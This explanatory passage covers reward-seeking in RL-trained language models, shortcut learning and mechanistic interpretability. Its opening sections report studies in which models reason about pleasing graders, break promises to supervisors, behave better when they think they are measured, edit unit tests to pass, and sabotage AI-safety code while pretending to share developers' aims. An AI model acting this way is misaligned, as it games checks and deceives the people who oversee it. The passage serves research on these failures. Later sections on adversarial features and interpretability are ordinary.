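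Unlike the robot, language models can draw on the idea of a grader before reinforcement learning begins, because their pre-training text includes many descriptions of how developers train and grade language models. A model may earn more reward if it considers what its grader probably checks and acts accordingly. Training then reinforces this reasoning along with the action.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, gives examples from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. In one, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4. The researchers picked this example because it is striking. In tests designed to bring out such behaviour,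 an early and a late version of the model reasoned explicitly about graders in 30 to 32 percent of attempts.

A model may also take its grader into account without writing about it. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor that Anthropic applied to the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training. The monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Anthropic also found that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. But a model can be aware of its grader without aiming to please it, and can even reason about the grader at length and then ignore it.

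### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that changing its beliefs about what the grader rewards changes what it does. The definition covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval for another purpose, such as avoiding further modification.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt may not change what a model believes the grader wants, because the model may doubt the statement or recognise a test. In one example, a model treated the stated preference as a trap and did what OpenAI's leadership wanted instead, which could itself be an attempt to please whoever was grading the test. The researchers used further training to implant the belief, so that it would seem like something the model already knew.

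The researchers began with choices of programming style that have no right answer. In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a longer for-loop. The researchers had a language model write thousands of documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers, set in a fictional world where the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents described only what the grader rewards and what users prefer, not what AI models do, so that the copies could not simply imitate models described in them.

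The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and users don't − rate when users want them and the grader doesn't

The gap is zero if the copies ignore these beliefs, positive if they follow the grader, and negative if they follow users.

The documents have to say that the grader and somebody else want different things, because a model can infer one party's wishes from another's. In early experiments, the researchers taught a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership that European law favoured comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must support the law, and wrote comprehensions. Likewise, a model that learns only that the grader likes comprehensions might write them because it assumes users like them too.

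The same method works for higher-stakes choices. In Broken Promises Coding, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but it needs the tool to finish the task. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, for an early and a late checkpoint (a saved version of the model) from the o3 run.

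| Percent of attempts with a broken promise | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Grader gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late checkpoint | 87 | 9 | 78 |

The late checkpoint broke promises about as often before it had read any documents, so the 87 percent doesn't mean that the documents taught it to. Learning that the grader rewards honesty almost stopped it, even though the same documents said that the leadership wanted the task finished. The early checkpoint broke fewer promises after either set of documents, perhaps because both sets discuss honesty so much. In a test where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

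This makes it hard to test whether a model is honest. If a model keeps its promises because it believes somebody is grading honesty, it will do well on an honesty test, but the result won't show how it behaves when it believes otherwise. Claude Fable 5.2 fits this pattern, since it cheated much less when told that a benchmark was measuring its behaviour.

### The trend over o3's training

For the style choices, Højmark and colleagues tested four checkpoints of o3, from early to late in the run. They compared every pair among four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional European law that they expected to matter least. They tested each pair with three style choices in both directions, which required training 36 separate copies of each checkpoint.

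They measured these gaps in *log-odds*, the logarithm of how often something happens divided by how often it doesn't. Log-odds compensate for the fact that a rate close to 0 or 100 percent has little room to move. On this scale, the broken-promise gap is about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one.

Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoint, whichever authority the grader was compared with. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less. If the late checkpoint were just better at absorbing documents of any kind, we would expect the gaps between users, leadership and the law to have grown as well.

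The trend was clear on short Python problems and in the broken-promises test, but mixed on tasks that combined coding with a moral dilemma and on more realistic programming exercises. The researchers don't know why. Those tasks may encourage less reward-seeking, or the models may have recalled the documents less often while working on them.

### Does the gap measure what it should?

To test the method on models with known aims, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified whom each version was trying to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this more to that version than to the method, because the original model already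 favoured the grader and the training to please users had worked least well. Their explanation is plausible, but the method still failed part of the test.

The better check uses models that someone else trained. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had used reinforcement learning to produce two reward hackers that learned to pass coding tasks by editing the unit tests. On short Python problems, the average grader gap for comprehensions rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the hacker version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15 points. This matches Redwood's impression that the gpt-oss model had learned to hack more strongly.

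The documents had nothing to do with editing tests, so the larger gap suggests that the hackers had learned something broader than a few tricks. Hacking doesn't require such broader learning. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that a model can hack out of narrow habit, for instance by always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without considering the grader. A reward-seeker may also behave well if it believes that the grader rewards good behaviour.

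The biggest limitation is that the trend comes from one training run of one model family. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so the results don't show how the released model behaved. The tasks were mostly short, and the method compares only the authorities the researchers thought of. A model that gave the grader more weight than users and leadership might give even more weight to something else, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models.

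vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the trend with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The effect didn't appear. This could mean that the training didn't make Olmo a reward-seeker, which is vigji's conclusion. But Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model could just reflect a poor set-up. Either way, it would be premature to assume that reinforcement learning always has the effect it had on o3.

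### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

In CoinRun, more varied training levels fixed the problem, because running right no longer reliably earned the reward once the coin could be anywhere. A system that aims for the reward itself does well in every environment, so more varied training may not fix reward-seeking.

*Physics of RL* goes further and suggests that variety could help reward-seeking spread. Its mathematical model divides a language model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that rely on *local skills*, ways of doing well in one environment. In the model, which kind comes to dominate depends on how well each works at the start, how quickly each improves with practice, and how much each carries over to other environments.

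A simplified calculation shows why the variety of training environments matters. Suppose reward-seeking starts in 1 of every 1,000 attempts and at first works slightly better than the local skills. Training can reinforce a habit only when it occurs, so a rare habit grows slowly. In one environment, reward-seeking might grow only to 1 in 950 attempts before practice brings the local skills up to the same level and removes its advantage. Now suppose there are more environments, and that reward-seeking carries over completely between them while local skills don't carry over at all. Each environment lowers the 1,000 by roughly another 50, so reward-seeking takes over with about 20 environments. If it starts in 1 of every 10,000 attempts, it needs about 200.

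The simulations in *Physics of RL* allow for partial transfer and for differences between environments, and they show a similar trade-off. Enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate, no matter how unlikely it is at the start.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that reward-seeking starts out working better on average. If it doesn't, and doesn't improve faster either, adding environments won't favor it. The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including that improving local skill at a task doesn't help the attempts that involve reasoning about reward. One reader objected that thinking about the grader takes effort, and that if it only works on top of local skill, a model would do better to spend that effort on the skill. Another questioned whether thinking about reward helps a model find good strategies, since aims closer to the task might lead it to better ones.

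Varied training should favour any ability that is useful in many environments, including those that developers want. As one commenter noted, arithmetic is useful in many environments but isn't reward-seeking. The mathematics alone can't show whether varied training produces a more competent model, a more reward-seeking one or both.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, tries to make such arguments more rigorous. It introduces *trait selection decomposition*, a formal framework for measuring the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and tests it on several training set-ups. The framework predicts that for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.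 Intuitively, when developers spread the same amount of training over more environments, skills specific to one environment get less practice, while a strategy that works everywhere gets practice in all of them.

### When learned hacking spreads

Reward-seeking is one way that training on a flawed reward could affect behaviour far from the original task, and a separate result from Anthropic suggests another. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a pre-trained model information about how to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in some of Anthropic's real coding environments, which they knew could be cheated. As expected, the model learned to cheat.

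It also began to misbehave in ways that earned no reward in those environments. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, including a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of attempts. Further safety training on ordinary chats made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

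A tendency to repeat rewarded actions doesn't explain the sabotage, because training had never rewarded it. One explanation is that the model learned something about what kind of system it was. Its pre-training text associates cheating with other bad conduct, so training that reinforces cheating may also strengthen that other conduct.

The researchers tested this by telling the model in its training instructions that reward hacking was acceptable in this setting. The model still hacked in nearly every attempt, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. Since the hacks and rewards were much the same in both cases, the difference must have come largely from whether hacking went against the model's instructions.

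This technique is called *inoculation prompting*. Højmark and colleagues say it narrows the difference between what developers ask for and what the grader rewards, so a model has less to gain from treating them as separate targets. They call it only a partial remedy, citing 2026 work by Dubiński and colleagues in which models could still generalise badly after such training, but the misbehaviour stayed hidden until something in the context triggered it.

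## What would count as a genuine solution

The boat in the lagoon, the agent that ran past the coin and the network that told stars from moons by their position all failed to do something their designers wanted. The requirements for success are less obvious, and researchers and philosophers use at least four criteria. A system might have a genuine solution if it *generalises as intended* and keeps working when incidental conditions change. It might also have to *use the intended features*, such as the shape of a star, or *carry out a correct method*. Or it might need the ability to *explain the solution and apply it*.

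A pupil who has mastered subtraction meets all four criteria. The criteria give different results for a student who passes an exam by rote, a machine that looks up all its answers in a stored table, and a classifier that relies on a real pattern no person can see.

### Rote learning and the stored table

Geirhos and colleagues describe two history students. Alice has spent weeks immersed in the story of Hannibal, while Bob learned the chapter by heart the night before. Bob does better on the exam, where they have to pick the number of elephants Hannibal had from three options. Educational researchers call his approach *surface learning*, and it helps on typical multiple-choice exams. But Bob would soon be stuck on a question the chapter doesn't answer, so by the criterion of generalisation he has not learned the history.

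The more answers a pupil has memorised, the harder the memorisation is to detect. There are 4,095 ways to subtract one two-digit number from another without getting a negative result. A pupil who memorised all of them would pass every test on two-digit numbers, including the problems with borrowing that expose the digit-by-digit shortcut, and would fail only on longer numbers. A test of generalisation therefore has to specify the range of problems that the solution should handle.

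In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block used an extreme case of memorisation to argue that behaviour alone can't show intelligence. His example is a machine built for the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for a fixed time, such as an hour, and tries to tell which is which. Suppose programmers store every possible hour-long conversation in which one side always replies sensibly. When the judge types a remark, the machine picks a stored conversation that begins with that remark and types the next line. After the judge replies, it picks a conversation that begins with those three lines and types the fourth, and it continues this way until time runs out.

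The machine would reply sensibly to anything the judge typed, but Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" (quoted in Drew McDermott, 2013, *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*).

Nobody could build this machine, because its table would have to cover 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible opening remarks of 500 characters, assuming a 100-character keyboard, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But Block's argument only requires the machine to be possible in principle. It generalises perfectly within the hour because its table covers every conversation. If it still lacks intelligence, then intelligence must depend on how a system produces its answers, a view Block calls *psychologism*.

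A genuine solution need not use the method a human would use. Block imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, but whose minds work very differently from ours. He thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that they aren't intelligent. Similarly, one pupil may work out 52 − 27 by borrowing and another by counting up from 27, and both are subtracting.

McDermott doubts that the table machine is as simple as it looks, because something has to produce the table. He thinks we have to treat it as an open possibility that a computer program could model a human mind. If one could, automatic rules for rewriting programs could turn it into the table, without anyone having to think up the replies. McDermott argues that the table would be an optimised version of the original program, with "the same intelligence, just a shorter lifespan". He thinks people dismiss the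 machine because they focus on the trivial look-up step and overlook the table as a whole.

We can build a small version of this by running a subtraction program on all 4,095 pairs of two-digit numbers, which produces the list that the pupil memorised. The list gives the same answers as the program for those pairs, but it has no answer for 152 − 27. Whether or not we say that the list contains the program's skill, someone who needs to subtract longer numbers is better off with the program.

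Block's machine has similar limits. McDermott points out that the argument needs a fixed time limit and judges who can't compare notes, since judges who did could notice that one table governs all their conversations. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, also faults the machine's behaviour, arguing that the machine lacks intelligence because of how it uses language rather than because of its inner processes.

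McDermott also discusses a proposal by Dowe and Hajek that a program should have to pass the Turing test while being of reasonable size. Such a program would have to compress information about the world, which a giant table doesn't do. The list of subtractions grows from 4,095 entries for two-digit numbers to 405,450 for three-digit ones, whereas a few lines of instructions cover numbers of any length. A size limit can therefore rule out a table but not a shortcut, since the instructions for taking the smaller digit from the larger are even shorter than those for proper subtraction. Researchers need tests that distinguish between compact methods, or evidence from inside the network, to find out which one it uses.

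### Real patterns that people can't see

*Adversarial examples* pose a problem for the criterion of intended features. They are inputs that someone has altered to make a network err, and the changes can be too small for people to notice. In a well-known case that Buckner reproduces, a network correctly labelled a photograph of a panda but answered "gibbon" with 99.3 percent confidence after a slight change to the pixels. Many took such errors as proof that networks had never learned the categories.

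Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the networks were responding to faint patterns that really do predict the label. They define a feature as any number that can be calculated from a picture, scaled so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two categories, labelled +1 and −1, they measure how useful the feature is by

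average of (label × feature)

A feature is useful if this average is clearly above zero. It is *robust* if the average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the most damaging small change allowed to each picture. Ilyas and colleagues study features that are useful but not robust.

A made-up example shows how a feature can be both reliable and fragile. Suppose each picture has 10,000 pixels, and each pixel is on average 0.02 units brighter than medium grey in pictures of cats and 0.02 units darker in pictures of dogs. Each pixel also varies independently, with a standard deviation of 1 unit. A single pixel indicates the right animal only 50.8 percent of the time. But averaging all 10,000 pixels reduces the standard deviation to 0.01, so the average brightness indicates the right animal 97.7 percent of the time.

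An attacker can darken every pixel in the cat pictures by 0.04 units and brighten every pixel in the dog pictures by the same amount. This change is tiny compared with a pixel's usual variation, but it moves the average for cats from 0.02 to −0.02. The feature now indicates the wrong animal 97.7 percent of the time, and by the formula above, its usefulness drops from 0.89 to −0.89.

To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They then picked a wrong category for each training picture, changed the picture slightly until the network assigned it to that category, and relabelled it with that category. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled, with pictures of dogs marked "cat". Finally, they trained new networks on this set and tested them on ordinary pictures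 with correct labels. They did the same with a restricted version of ImageNet.

| Accuracy on ordinary pictures, percent | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original pictures and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Wrong category chosen at random for each picture | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Same wrong category for every picture of a kind | 43.7 | 64.4 |

In the last row, the new network scored 43.7 percent on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would score 10 percent. Learning what the objects look like would not explain this score, because if every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will get every ordinary picture of a dog wrong. The network must have learned a good deal from changes that people can't see.

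The network used to alter the pictures had learned from correct labels, so the new networks were in a sense learning from it. But they could learn its categories only through the small changes the researchers had used it to make. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that when the wrong categories were chosen at random, visible features could also have carried a little information about the label.

They also ran the reverse experiment, building a training set limited to the features used by a network that had learned to resist attacks. Ordinary training on this set produced networks that were much harder to fool. Buckner notes that these networks were also less accurate on natural pictures, as we would expect if the missing features had been useful.

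Some adversarial examples don't use predictive features. Ilyas and colleagues cite examples of this kind by Nakkiran, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls them *adversarial bugs*, blind spots specific to one set of weights.

Buckner suggests that some of the features invisible to people may be discoveries, which we may fail to use only because our perception isn't sharp enough. His example is protein folding, where DeepMind's AlphaFold outperformed specialists who had spent their careers on the problem. He speculates that networks may succeed there by detecting intricate patterns similar to the ones that adversarial attacks exploit. He thinks we shouldn't fault a network for detecting patterns we can't, just as we don't fault Einstein for seeing things in the equations of gravity that others had missed. He accepts that adversarial examples are still a security threat.

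The experiments with mislabelled pictures support only part of this suggestion. Their test pictures came from the same source as the original training pictures, so the experiments show only that the invisible patterns are predictive within that collection, as the position of the stars and moons was in its own. Suppose one X-ray classifier relies on an invisible trace left by the scanner and another on an invisible trace left by the disease. Neither uses a feature its designers had in mind, so both fail the criterion of intended features. Testing them at a new hospital could show that only the second has learned something about pneumonia.

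### Explaining a concept without being able to use it

A system can also describe a solution that it fails to apply. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyming scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but when researchers asked it to write in that scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme. When asked about those words, it seemed to recognise that they didn't rhyme. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) calls this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of legend.

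Mancoridis and colleagues begin by explaining why exams work for people. An exam contains only a tiny fraction of the possible questions, but people tend to misunderstand a concept in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake. The paper defines a *keystone* as a minimal set of questions that only a person who has understood the concept can answer entirely correctly.

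Suppose that pupils either subtract properly or always take the smaller digit from the larger. The single problem 52 − 27 is then a keystone, because only proper subtraction gives 25. But a program that prints "25" whatever the problem also gets it right. An exam designed for people is therefore a valid test of a model if the model can misunderstand the concept only in the ways people do. (Strictly, this condition is sufficient but not necessary. A misunderstanding that no person would have does no harm if it also leads to a wrong answer in the exam.)

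Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, using a correct definition as initial evidence that a model understood a concept. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. They then had to decide whether something was an example of a concept, produce their own example, or edit one so that it did or didn't fit. The *potemkin rate* is the share of these tasks that a model gets wrong when it has defined the concept correctly.

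| Potemkin rate | Classifying | Producing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| All seven models | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The researchers doubled the error rates for classifying, so 1 means no better than guessing between yes and no. Before doubling, the models' error rate on those questions was about 27 percent. The other two columns are ordinary error rates.

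In another test, models produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later had to judge which it was. GPT-4o disagreed with itself 32 percent of the time, and the reasoning model o3-mini only 1.5 percent. A model with a consistent but mistaken idea of a concept would agree with itself, so learning the wrong rule can't explain all of GPT-4o's errors.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply. This is a serious problem for the claim that no human would give such a combination of answers, because Mancoridis and colleagues didn't test people on the tasks. They only use examples to argue that people who understand the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes. The post also argues that doubling inflates the rates, but it goes too far by halving all three columns, since only the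 classification rates were doubled.

The researchers also tested a tougher keystone that required some correct classifications as well as a definition, and the results improved only modestly. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then got ten more questions right. That is a strict test, since someone who gets each question right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 60 percent of the time.

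All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so we can infer little about current ones from these rates. The study does show that, for the models it tested, a good definition was weak evidence that a model could use the concept. Anyone who needs a system to both explain and apply a solution should therefore test the two abilities separately.

### When "genuine" is only a term of praise

Requiring an explanation can also exclude too much. Bringsjord and colleagues argued in 2018 that deep networks are incapable of "real" learning. They reserve that term for cases where the learner can use formal definitions to demonstrate what it has learned, as a student does when proving a theorem. Buckner points out that by this standard, children don't really learn to walk, talk or recognise objects.

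He warns that words such as "genuine" and "real" are often "baldly honorific". They express approval without naming a testable property, so a critic can adopt a stricter standard whenever a system meets the old one. The neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro describes a related pattern he calls the *mimicry trap*, in which people accept that a performance happened but dismiss it as imitation. He finds it in today's debates about language models, in research on animals, and in the eighteenth-century reception of the enslaved poet Phillis Wheatley.

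Buckner also worries that such definitions decide in advance a question that research should answer. He notes that even in mathematics, studies of students suggest that perception and pattern-matching contribute more to formal demonstrations than we might assume.

Critics can avoid the charge of moving the goalposts by fixing the criterion before the test. If researchers decide that the CoinRun agent should collect the coin wherever it is, and then move the coin, they can say that the agent failed without having to define "real" learning. Likewise, someone who says that a Breakout program must cope with a higher paddle has to give credit to a program that does. They can add requirements later, but the new test measures something else and doesn't cancel the earlier result.

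A fixed criterion can still be bad. Bringsjord's requirement, for example, is quite definite but gives the wrong answer about toddlers. It therefore helps to check a criterion first on cases where we already know the answer.

Stating the criterion can also show that two sides are arguing about different things. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges the work of Ilyas and colleagues by testing whether networks can learn good general representations of images from the invisible features alone. Ilyas and colleagues tested whether those features predict the labels of ordinary pictures. A feature could pass one test and fail the other, and calling it "real" or "not real" would add no information beyond those two results.

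### Choosing a criterion for a purpose

None of the four criteria gives a satisfactory answer in every case.

| | Student who learned by rote | Table machine | Classifier using an invisible pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalises as intended | Not beyond the chapter | Yes, for an hour | On ordinary pictures, but not under attack |
| Uses the intended features | No | Yes, the whole conversation | No |
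| Carries out a correct method | No | Disputed | Depends on what causes the pattern |
| Can explain and apply it | Can only repeat the explanation | Yes, for an hour | Can only apply it |

Buckner lists several reasons for comparing people with machines, including replacing human labour, modelling the human mind and deciding how we should treat other kinds of agent. The right criterion for a genuine solution depends on the reason for the comparison.

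Generalisation matters most to someone deciding whether to use a system, as long as they specify in advance which conditions it has to handle. A face-recognition system at a border has to withstand deliberate attacks, so relying on fragile features that people can't see is a weakness. Relying on such features matters much less in predicting how a protein folds, because nobody is tampering with the input.

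It is hard to test how a model behaves in some conditions, such as when it believes nobody is grading it. Evidence about the model's method is then worth the effort to get, because it gives a reason to expect good or bad behaviour in conditions nobody has tested.

The intended features matter to psychologists who use networks as models of human vision, since a network that recognises cats by patterns people cannot see is a poor model of how people do it, however accurate it is. Buckner describes a common version of this requirement, that a model should share people's *competence*, or underlying ability, but need not reproduce every limit on their *performance* in a particular test. He cautions that researchers can define a competence in different ways, so disagreements about values may look like disagreements about facts. Features can also matter for fairness. An employer may not want hiring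 software to use an applicant's sex, even if sex predicts the decisions in the training data. Geirhos and colleagues point out, however, that in medicine the aim may be to do better than people, so copying how people decide could be a mistake.

Being able to explain an answer matters when other people have to check it or learn from it, as with a tutor or a medical adviser. But it is a poor general test of learning, because people can do many things they can't explain.

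The best first test of whether a network has merely learned a shortcut that satisfies its training signal is whether it generalises under conditions chosen in advance. A network can pass this test using an unfamiliar method, but not using a rule that works only because the training data allowed it. If two methods would give the same answers on every test anyone can run, researchers can settle the question only by finding out which one the network uses.

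## What networks compute inside: algorithms, patchworks and checked proofs

To find out which method a network uses, researchers can read every weight and every *activation*, the number that a unit outputs for a particular input. Working out what millions or billions of these numbers do together is much harder. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* therefore look for a *circuit*, a small group of parts that carries out most of the computation for one task, and try to describe its method.

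Researchers often start with a *probe*, a simple formula that recovers some quantity from the activations. A successful probe shows that the network holds the information, but the network may hardly use it, as with the bird classifiers that Kirichenko and colleagues studied. So researchers also intervene. In *ablation*, they switch off part of the network, usually by setting its activations to zero or to their average. In *patching*, they replace its activations with those recorded on a different input. If they have described the circuit correctly, they should be able to predict how each intervention changes the answer.

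Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have memorised a similar sentence, or first worked out that Dallas is in Texas. The researchers found activity that seemed to represent Texas and replaced it with the activity that represented California in another prompt. The model then answered "Sacramento", so the intermediate step was affecting the answer. They also found shortcut reasoning running alongside the two steps, so both can contribute to the same answer.

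### Adding by rotation

The best-understood case of a network learning an exact method is a very small one-layer transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). This is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours instead of 12, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

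The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.

Nanda and colleagues worked out that the trained network adds by rotating. It represents each number as an angle and combines two angles with these identities from school trigonometry:

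cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers to add, and *w* is the angle for one step. The network then gives each possible answer *c* a score of

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

which is highest when *c* is the correct sum.

On an ordinary clock, one hour is 30 degrees, so 8 o'clock plus 6 hours is 240 degrees plus 180 degrees. The cosines of these angles are −0.5 and −1, and their sines are −0.87 and 0. The first identity gives 0.5 and the second gives 0.87, which are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The answer 2 gets a score of 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 get 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, gets −1.

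With 113 hours, one step is only about 3.2 degrees, so an answer that is off by one would score 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer's 1. The network avoids such near ties by adding up the scores from five different step sizes, which are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times the basic step. If all five count equally, the correct answer gets 5 and an answer that is one too high gets about −2.

The researchers based this description on several observations. When they broke down the network's representation of the numbers into waves, only six of 56 possible frequencies were noticeably strong, and the later parts of the network used five of those six. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely followed a formula with a single frequency. A weighted sum of five cosines accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the network's 1.4 million output scores.

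They then tested the description by ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss significantly. Removing everything except the five lowered it by 70 percent, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful. When they removed the corresponding patterns from the hidden units' activity, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 of a network that gives all 113 answers the same probability.

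Knowing the method also let the researchers see when the network had learned it. They went back through the training run and measured how well the network did on its training pairs with the five frequencies removed. For the first 1,400 passes, it improved just as much without them, because it was memorising. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it depended on them more and more as it replaced memorised answers with rotation, but the ordinary training and test losses hardly changed. The test score jumped only afterwards, as the network lost what it had memorised.

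The training loss alone can't explain this change, because the memorised answers already satisfied it. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to *weight decay*, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight a little at each step. Weight decay favours rotation, which needs smaller weights than memorising thousands of sums. Without weight decay or something similar, their networks never generalised.

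Other networks have learned similar methods. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in a network that does modular addition with pictures of numbers. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews work in which different training settings led to different circuits for the same sums. A network with a perfect score on modular addition can't have memorised only a fraction of the pairs, but the score doesn't show which general method it learned.

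### Patchwork arithmetic

Nanda's networks did only modular addition, whereas language models pick up arithmetic while learning to predict text, and their methods look much less tidy. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models, mainly Llama3-8B, which has eight billion weights. They used patching to find the parts that matter for simple arithmetic. While the model processed 226 − 68, for example, they replaced one part's activations with those from 21 + 17 and measured how far the answer moved from 158 towards 38. The circuit they found accounts for 96 percent of the model's performance by their measure. In the middle and later layers, about 200 units per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough.

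Most of these units follow a simple rule. One is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result has a particular remainder. Several rules together can determine the answer, though no single rule does. Suppose one unit raises the scores of numbers between 150 and 180, another raises those between 140 and 160, and a third raises those ending in 8. Then 158 is the only number whose score all three raise.

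Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They sorted 91 percent of the most important units into types of rule, then switched off one type at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95 percent on problems the rule covered, and by less on other problems. The model could still solve many of the covered problems because other rules also supported the right answer. When they switched off the units whose rules applied to a particular problem, the model did much worse than when they switched off the same number of unrelated units.

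The rules also help to explain the model's mistakes. On average, more rules applied to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right, but those rules together gave the correct answer slightly less support. The researchers conclude that the models neither memorise sums nor follow a robust algorithm. They acknowledge that they chose the types of rule by looking for patterns people can recognise, which could make a more unified method look like a collection of unrelated rules.

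A later study of a closely related model suggests that this may have happened, at least for addition. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as what month comes six months after August. The model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. It does this even though it represents months in a circle and so could have rotated around a 12-month clock, as Nanda's networks did.

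The researchers showed this by patching activity from the month question into a plain addition problem, which made the model output 14. Sometimes it output 114, perhaps because month questions never require a hundreds digit. Patching activity from 6 + 8 into a month question made it output February. Even when the model got the month wrong, patching often showed that it had added correctly. For example, when asked which month is twenty months after October, it could reach 30 but fail to convert that into a month.

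In one layer, 28 units do most of this addition, and the model uses the same units for numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Switching them off lowered its accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 percent, while switching off all the other units of that kind in the layer lowered it only to 86 percent. The 28 units form groups that track the sum in cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. If the sum is 14, the first group indicates that it is even, the second that it leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, and the groups with longer cycles narrow down its size.

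A unit that responds to every even sum looks like a heuristic on its own, but together with units for the other cycles it is part of a general way to add. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophical paper, describes this circuit as several computations that are ambiguous separately but clear in combination. It also argues that finding the circuit gives us a reason to trust the model on sums it has never seen, as long as the circuit still determines the answer.

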